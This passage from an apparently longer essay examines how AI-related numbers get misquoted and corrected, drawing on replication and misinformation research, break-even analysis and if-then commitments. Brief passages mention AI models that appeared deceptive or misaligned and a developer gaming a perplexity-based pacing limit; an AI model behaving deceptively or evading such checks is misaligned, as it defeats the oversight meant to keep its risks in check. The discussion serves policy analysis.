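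The share of citations that were favourable to the ego-depletion study fell from 79 per cent before the replication to 77 per cent after it. For a study claiming that facial expressions affect how funny people find cartoons, the share fell from 88 to 78 per cent. Most articles that cited either study did not mention its replication. In 2019, three years after the ego-depletion replication came out, only 18 per cent of the articles citing the original study also cited the replication. Scientists can have good reasons to doubt a replication, but of the 60 articles that cited both the original and the replication and still favoured the original, only 31 gave any reasons.

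*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared 80 papers from three large replication projects. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year, and the gap did not close after the failures became public. Only 12 per cent of later citations acknowledged the failure.

This study's headline number was unreliable. UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, said that non-replicable papers "are cited 153 times more". Horizons' *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* repeated this as "over 150 times more often". The mistake was easy to make because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's paper also uses the phrase "153 times less". A quick check would have caught it. If a typical paper in Nature gets about 40 citations a year, one with 153 times as many would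 get over 6,000.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a blog post named after the paper, points out the error and suggests reporting a ratio such as 1.5 or 2 instead. It also quotes Carol Ting, who objects to classifying papers as replicable or non-replicable by whether a single repeat reached statistical significance. A commenter adds that surprising results attract citations and are also more likely to be flukes, so the gap need not mean that reviewers were lax. These are good objections to Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's explanation for the gap, but they weaken the 12 per cent figure less, because it comes from reading what later papers wrote.

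Other studies disagree about the gap. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, found no relation between a paper's citations and its replicability, though papers with more media attention were less likely to replicate. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, found little sign that 95 replications had changed how often people cited the original studies.

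*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that scientists do respond to failed replications. It compared the citations of 228 papers after they failed to replicate with what each paper's earlier course would have predicted, which avoids comparing famous papers with obscure ones. Citations fell by 14 per cent on average, from about 24 a year to 21, a small drop for findings that may not be real. The decline grew with time, though other events, such as general worry about small samples, may explain part of it.

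Even when a journal formally retracts a paper, others may keep citing it. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) describes a study of clinical trials in which retractions and official warnings made almost no difference to citations. The researchers were not surprised, because the notices had come years after publication. *When Collaborative Maintenance Falls Short* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers on Wikipedia. About 72 per cent either predated the retraction or lacked a warning, and these stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.7 years. Editors fixed them sooner when a bot had flagged the paper, but took longer when many scientists had cited it.

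### How repetition creates authority

A claim can also look well established without anyone testing it again. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one medical belief through 242 papers and 675 citations. The belief was that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in the muscles of people with a certain muscle disease and damages them. Ten of the papers had original data. The four that supported the belief received 94 per cent of the citations to these ten, roughly 50 each, while the six that weakened it received about two each.

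Much of the support for the belief spread through review articles. Greenberg counted every chain of citations between papers and found that 63 per cent of the supportive chains ran through a single review, which had no data of its own on the question. One part of the belief, that the protein appears before other damage, began as a hypothesis that papers came to state as fact after it had been cited often enough. When Greenberg simulated a literature that cited both sides, five of the six neglected papers became leading authorities.

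The closest parallel to the AI numbers is about farming. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) examined 3,693 documents to trace the claims that irrigation produces 40 per cent of the world's crops and accounts for 70 per cent of the fresh water people withdraw. Between 60 and 80 per cent of citation chains ended in a document that had no data or did not contain the number. Recalculating the shares from the available data gave ranges of 18 to 50 per cent for crops (using wheat and maize) and 45 to 90 per cent for water. Many documents also confused water withdrawn with water consumed, the same mistake that Hao corrected in *Empire of AI*.

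Careless copying evidently weakened claims almost as often as it strengthened them. A hedged claim became a firm one in about 9 per cent of the citation chains, and a firm claim became a hedged one in about 8 per cent.

### Whether people believe a correction

Citation counts don't show what people believe. Psychologists test belief directly by telling people something false, correcting it and asking what they think. Many then combine the results of such experiments in a statistical summary called a meta-analysis.

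In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2023) combined 205 results from 74 reports with 60,861 participants. They concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science "were, on average, not successful". The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers), which they could not distinguish from zero. It fell to 0.11 after they fixed some coding mistakes.

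Simmons (2025) explained in *Meaningless Means #4* that this discouraging average also mixed two measures with opposite signs: how far a correction moved people's beliefs, and how much of the false belief remained. Simmons compared this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost gives zero, even though the dieter lost weight. When the two measures were analysed separately, corrections moved beliefs by 0.48 standard deviations, and false beliefs persisted by 0.39. Simmons advised against quoting even these figures because the experiments differed too much to average.

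Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same criticism in the journal that had published the meta-analysis. They estimated that 35 per cent of the papers citing it had used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answered that they had never suggested this and put the effect of corrections at 0.39. They counted only six such papers out of 52, compared with their critics' 18. They did not count even a paper that summarised their result as debunking being "on average ineffective", because it was describing the pooled measure. Few readers would draw that distinction. They are right that the detailed results were in the original article, but most people remember the abstract rather than the details.

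Earlier meta-analyses also suggest that corrections work, though less well outside the laboratory. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) found a correlation of 0.48 between correction and belief when researchers had invented the false claim, but only 0.14 when it was already circulating. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) found that misinformation keeps some influence after a correction, though the average effect was only 0.05.

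The effect of a correction also wears off. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people in which fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but most of the change was gone within two weeks. Reminders made the change last longer. Meanwhile, the false claim may keep circulating, and people tend to rate a statement as truer when they see it again. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) examined this tendency across 182 studies.

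### Where AI numbers fit and where they differ

Much of this research matches the AI cases. As people repeated the figure for a chatbot query, they dropped its "at most" and the figure gained authority. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when the claim came from a credible source, people had heard it many times, or the correction was late. Most of the twelve numbers met at least two of these conditions.

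They also found that corrections work better when the original source delivers them. The AI cases only partly support this, because a correction can't persuade people who never see it. Hao's correction changed the book's wording, but Sina still reported METR's old slowdown finding as news after METR released newer data.

The AI numbers were corrected sooner than the findings that Hardwicke and colleagues studied, where the large replication came between one and a half and 28 years after the original experiment. Many critics in the AI field read each other's work within hours, and some authors pay people who find errors.

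The larger difference is that AI changes while people are still discussing the number. A failed replication is evidence that the original finding was never true. A new study of AI may find the opposite of an old one because it tested a newer model, and both can be right. METR's time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year. Over the median lag of seven months, that comes to

10^(7/12) ≈ 3.8

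so a typical correction arrives after models have become able to handle tasks nearly four times as long. The correction then starts to go out of date as well.

This also makes it harder to measure how widely corrections are noticed. Citing a retracted paper as sound is a mistake, but it is not a mistake to cite RAND's result while noting that it concerns models from summer 2023. A citation count would treat both as failures to notice. Wikipedia's bot can flag retracted papers because a database lists them, but AI results that are only out of date get no such notice.

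### The limits of eight chosen cases

The seven-month median depends heavily on what counts as a correction. If a caveat in the source counts, seven of the twelve lags are zero and so is the median. The lag for biological uplift falls from about 15 months to two if the earliest published criticism is treated as the correction instead of the newer model. The lag for the 2047 figure rises from 11 months to 32 if the next survey is treated as the correction.

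The evidence on the direction of the corrections is no stronger. Seven out of twelve is 58 per cent, but even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way. This sample is not random, and several rows share a source, including three from AI Impacts surveys, so one research group's habits count more than once. A different choice of cases could easily have produced a majority of numbers that understated what AI can do.

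The uptake column has the weakest evidence. Most of its entries rest on a few examples of people repeating an old figure, which show that some people missed the correction but not how many did. The "more than 10 per cent" estimate is three months old, so nobody yet knows which version people will remember.

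## How to build arguments that survive a corrected number

Most numbers about AI go out of date, if only because the models change. Authors can't prevent this, but they can make a number harder to misread and check how much of their argument depends on it. Advice on how to do this is more common than evidence that it works.

### Publishing a number

Muehlhauser (2017) wrote guidance for the American funder Open Philanthropy on what he called "reasoning transparency". Readers want to know how much an analysis should change their minds, but many scientific papers give little indication of how confident their authors are in each claim. Muehlhauser asks authors to open with a summary that links to the details, identify the most important considerations, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it.

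Support for a claim can be weak as long as the author admits it. In one of his own reports, Muehlhauser guessed that developing a better way to measure sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million, and added that his cost figures came from vague memories of conversations and might be off by a factor of ten. In another passage he introduced a claim with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)". If the figure of 3 watt-hours per chatbot query had carried a note like that, readers would have known that nobody had measured ChatGPT's electricity use.

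Giving a range prepares readers for a revision. One of Muehlhauser's examples is David Roodman's estimate of the chance of a geomagnetic storm as strong as the one in 1859. Roodman first put it at 0.33 per cent per decade, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 4 per cent, and later raised it to 0.70 per cent, with an interval from 0 to 11.6 per cent. The best estimate doubled but stayed well inside the old interval. Someone who remembered only "0.33 per cent" would have thought the first estimate badly wrong.

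Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a range for every model it scores. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scores 154.0, with bounds of 151.5 and 158.4 in the next two columns, so anyone who copies the whole row also copies the range.

People misread seven of the twelve numbers in the comparison above even though the source stated the limit, so the position of a caveat matters. In its report on Anthropic, METR put the notice about the company's redactions above the findings. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to mark each conclusion that draws on evidence the public can't see. AI Impacts suspects that its terse write-up of the 2022 survey caused some of the misunderstandings about extinction. It tests its survey questions by having people think aloud while they answer. Writers could test a headline sentence too, by asking someone outside the field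 to repeat it a day later.

Version numbers help readers tell a change in the measure from a change in the AI. When the AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates in April 2026, it listed METR's switch to Time Horizon 1.1 separately from new models' results and from Kokotajlo's lower requirement for full automation. A change log can be as short as the note under Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which gives an update's date and what it added.

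Regular updates make it easier to admit a change, because the author can revise a number without first deciding that something has gone wrong. The AI Futures Project plans to revise its forecasts every quarter, in whichever direction the evidence points, and Anthropic has committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Authors can also pay people who find errors. The AI Futures Project gave titotal $500, a small sum for the size of the correction, though titotal might have written the critique anyway. Companies have more experience paying people who report security flaws. Anthropic's program to pay people who find ways around its safeguards has hundreds of participants.

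Full transparency takes a lot of work. GiveWell, which recommends charities, supported one review with 125 endnotes, archived copies of most sources and a list of open questions. Muehlhauser thinks this is more than most analysts should attempt. Open Philanthropy explained in *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that it had decided against sharing nearly all of its reasoning. An author with limited time should concentrate on the few numbers the conclusion depends on.

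### Quoting a number

Anyone quoting a result should state the people studied, the question, the AI model and the date. "AI slows programmers by 19 per cent" has none of these. A better version is "In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on large projects they knew well when they could use AI, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet." Some researchers, such as Gupta and colleagues, already give the models' dates when they cite an older result.

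A figure may also need a comparison. The 15 per cent response rate of the 2023 extinction survey looks poor on its own. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26 per cent, but about 10 per cent was normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The survey's rate was therefore not unusually low, although the missing 85 per cent are still a problem.

People who quote a number should also check whether the original has changed. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared three versions of a paragraph that Anthropic filed with American regulators before selling shares. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met a threshold in its safety policy, and deleted a sentence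 saying that none of its current models exceeded it. Because Zinner's listed co-author is a bot, anyone who wants to rely on the comparison should also read the filings.

None of this shows that careful quotation reduces errors overall. The best evidence is indirect and comes from people who checked sources and found mistakes that many others had repeated. For example, 1a3orn found that the classroom exercise on pandemics had no comparison group.

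### Finding the break-even point

Someone making a decision can ask how wrong a number would need to be to change the decision. This is a form of sensitivity testing, which means varying the inputs of a calculation to see whether the conclusion changes. The value at which the conclusion changes is the break-even point.

Suppose that a safeguard costs $10 million a year and removes a fifth of the risk of a disaster that would cause $1 trillion of damage. If the yearly chance of the disaster is p, the safeguard prevents an average loss of 0.2 × p × $1 trillion a year. It pays for itself if

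p > $10 million ÷ (0.2 × $1 trillion) = 0.005%

or one in 20,000. Now suppose that experts revise their estimate of p from 1.5 to 0.3 per cent. (Biosecurity experts gave these two figures for a human-caused epidemic, under different assumptions about AI.) The average loss prevented falls from $3 billion to $600 million a year, which is still 60 times the cost of the safeguard. People can go on arguing about the estimate without delaying the decision.

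More expensive measures do not have this margin:

| Yearly cost | Break-even risk per year | Worth it at 1.5%? | Worth it at 0.3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.005% | Yes | Yes |
| $2 billion | 1% | Yes | No |
| $100 billion | 50% | No | No |

The revision reverses the answer for the $2 billion measure. The case for the $100 billion measure depends entirely on the estimate, because its supporters would have to show the disaster is more likely than not in any given year.

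The other inputs need the same test. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) cites an estimate that Covid-19 would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024. A disaster that expensive would lower the break-even risk for the $100 billion measure to 3.6 per cent. The share of the risk removed may be the weakest input. If the $10 million safeguard removed only a thousandth of the risk instead of a fifth, its break-even would rise to 1 per cent, and the experts' revision would then matter. The method is least useful for extinction, because people disagree about what loss to enter.

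### One long chain or many considerations

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation, contrasts two ways of reaching a decision. Sequence thinking breaks it into a chain of questions, takes the best guess at each and accepts whatever follows. Karnofsky's example is Robin Hanson's argument for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. It depends on ten propositions, each of which Hanson thought 50 to 80 per cent likely. The chance that all ten are true is therefore between

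0.5^10 ≈ 0.1% and 0.8^10 ≈ 11%

If one of the conditions really has a chance of one in 100,000, or if Hanson overlooked another condition that unlikely, the answer is far too high.

Cluster thinking means considering a decision from several perspectives and weighting each by how robust it is. An uncertain argument can't outweigh everything else just by producing an enormous number. If a shaky calculation makes one cause 100,000 times more valuable than another, Karnofsky gives that calculation no more weight than if the result had been ten times. Correcting one number then weakens one perspective and leaves the others unchanged.

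The argument for testing AI models before release can be built as a chain or a cluster. As a chain, it might go from METR's time horizon to a date for automated research, then to superintelligence and a probability of extinction, so a mistake in the first step would affect all the others. As a cluster, it could combine the time horizon with three separate reasons: the hack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, the better weapons plans that people wrote with Claude Opus 4, and the concern of more than 1,000 AI researchers. An error in the time horizon wouldn't affect the other three.

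Karnofsky still thought the world needed more sequence thinking, which lets people see exactly where they disagree and can lead to strange but true conclusions. Karnofsky admits to having first resisted several ideas that later seemed extremely important, including some warnings about global catastrophes, because they looked like naive chains of logic. Cluster thinking often involves suspicion of unusual conclusions, which counts against any warning of extinction, sound or not. Karnofsky's compromise is to investigate with sequence thinking and usually make the final choice with cluster thinking.

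Clusters are also harder to argue with, because someone may find no fault in an argument and still give it little weight. Karnofsky suggests asking how uncertain the argument is and whether arguments based on substantially different models of the world reach the same conclusion.

But arguments that look different may share a source. If each of three arguments has a 30 per cent chance of being unsound, all three fail about 3 per cent of the time when they are independent, but up to 30 per cent of the time when they rest on the same evidence. In November 2026 Cotra concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed its threshold for faster research. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full self-improvement less than a year away, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to 2027. Each added some reasoning, but all relied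 on the METR report of 5 November, so they aren't three independent confirmations. A simple check is to remove one source from every argument that uses it and see what support remains.

### If-then commitments

People can also agree to act on a future measurement instead of a forecast. In the Carnegie paper, Karnofsky calls such agreements if-then commitments. Under these commitments, if an AI model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must delay the model until certain protections are in place.

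In the paper's main example, the trigger is a model whose advice could give a malicious amateur a substantial chance, perhaps over 10 per cent, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then release the model only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it.

People can agree on the protections without agreeing on when such a model will arrive. Those who expect it next year can expect the protections to start then, while those who think it will never arrive can expect to pay for little more than testing. Correcting a forecast changes what both groups expect but leaves their agreement in place.

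Developers mostly test for dangerous abilities with quick tests that are easier than the real task. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model is not dangerous, but passing one proves little. The Carnegie Endowment therefore recommends acting when tests suggest that a dangerous ability is near, without waiting for proof.

Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed. The policy had some success. To meet its own standard, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous requests about weapons, and it activated the full set of protections in May 2025. Karnofsky, who had joined the company by then, believes its models would be easier to misuse without something like the policy (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026).

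Anthropic's thresholds turned out to be less clear than the company had hoped. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" for biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests are not enough to argue that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time the results come in.

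In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its protections were not ready. Its main reason was that if it paused while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead. Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line", and that binding commitments were harder to get right than he had thought.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a matter of trust, because the company had abandoned many earlier commitments. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have hurt the company badly. They first disliked the change, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not keep. They still object that Anthropic largely grades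 its own work.

### When the threshold falls inside the range

Anthropic's threshold for faster research was a doubling of the pace of progress. That fell within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, so the measurement could not show whether the company had crossed the threshold.

In August 2026 Anthropic stated publicly that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR read a private version of the same report and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". "Less than two" could also describe 1.1, so it doesn't show how close the figure was to the threshold.

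When Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy reasonably allows this because, as Zinner explains, test scores improve only after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for the scores may act too late. But the commitment was meant to avoid arguments about forecasts, and it now depends on a forecast that the public can't see enough of to judge.

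Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI ability has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale, where one more degree always means the same increase in temperature. If so, whether AI ability is growing "twice as fast" depends partly on the index used to measure it.

Developers could also manipulate a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on how well models predict text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a limit would be better than nothing, but warn that a developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. That model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit.

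Even so, as with compute thresholds, a rough trigger is good enough for a modest response, such as further tests or an outside review. Pausing a company's research requires much better evidence and may require agreement from other companies or governments.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that if people in 2020 had written triggers for pausing AI development, they would have included AI that appears deceptive or misaligned. Models have since behaved that way, and development has continued. The essay says companies should honour the commitments people would have made. Its warning that people get used to approaching dangers is fair, but it is easy to invent a trigger after the event. A written commitment from the time would be much stronger evidence that a company had changed its own threshold.

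### Objections to careful numbers

Numbers with caveats may not spread. Katja Grace's chart of the individual survey answers never became as famous as the line about half of AI researchers. The best response is to build the caveat into the shortest version of the claim. "Half of those who replied" is only one word longer than "half of AI researchers". Even a short caveat can get lost, though, and most people who repeated "at most 2.9 watt-hours" dropped the "at most". An author who insists on accurate wording may reach fewer people.

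A range can also be so wide that it is almost impossible to refute, such as a forecast of "between next year and 2100". Authors can avoid this by attaching a probability to each range, giving a best guess inside it and tracking how often their ranges turn out to be right. If a forecaster's 90 per cent ranges contain the true value every time over a long record, the ranges are too wide. Nobody can build such a record for extinction, which is one reason people dispute whether to state a probability for it at all.

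An argument that no correction could weaken may no longer depend on evidence. A correction could defeat the case for the $10 million safeguard, which fails if the risk is below 0.005 per cent. The argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is harder to test. The paper rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments. A new estimate of p(doom) would not affect that argument. It is a good reason to look for choices that make AI safer, but deciding how much to spend on them or how long to delay a model still requires some estimate of the risk and of how much each choice would reduce it.

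### Naming the correction in advance

Authors should therefore state, along with the conclusion, which correction would change it. Muehlhauser includes this among the things that readers want to know about any analysis. For the $10 million safeguard, the statement could read: "Drop this if the yearly risk is below 0.005 per cent. If the risk is 0.3 per cent, drop it if it removes less than a third of 1 per cent of that risk." The second condition comes from

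$10 million ÷ (0.3% × $1 trillion) ≈ 0.33%

A reader who sees a new estimate can then check at once whether it matters.

Writing down what an argument depends on can also expose a weak argument before anyone acts on it. An investor selling Nvidia shares in January 2025 might have written, "This depends on $6 million being the full cost of the model," an assumption DeepSeek's report had already ruled out.

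Editors and funders could require such a statement for any number that supports a recommendation. Scientists do something similar when they register their main comparison before a trial, as Hong and colleagues did for their laboratory study of novices.

Authors will sometimes name the wrong correction, or learn something that makes the old condition unreasonable. They should be free to revise the condition if they record the date and the reason. Karnofsky asks people to judge such changes on their merits instead of treating each one as a broken promise. That is reasonable when the change comes well before the evidence. If an author relaxes the condition just before the evidence meets it, readers have good reason to ask for a stronger explanation.
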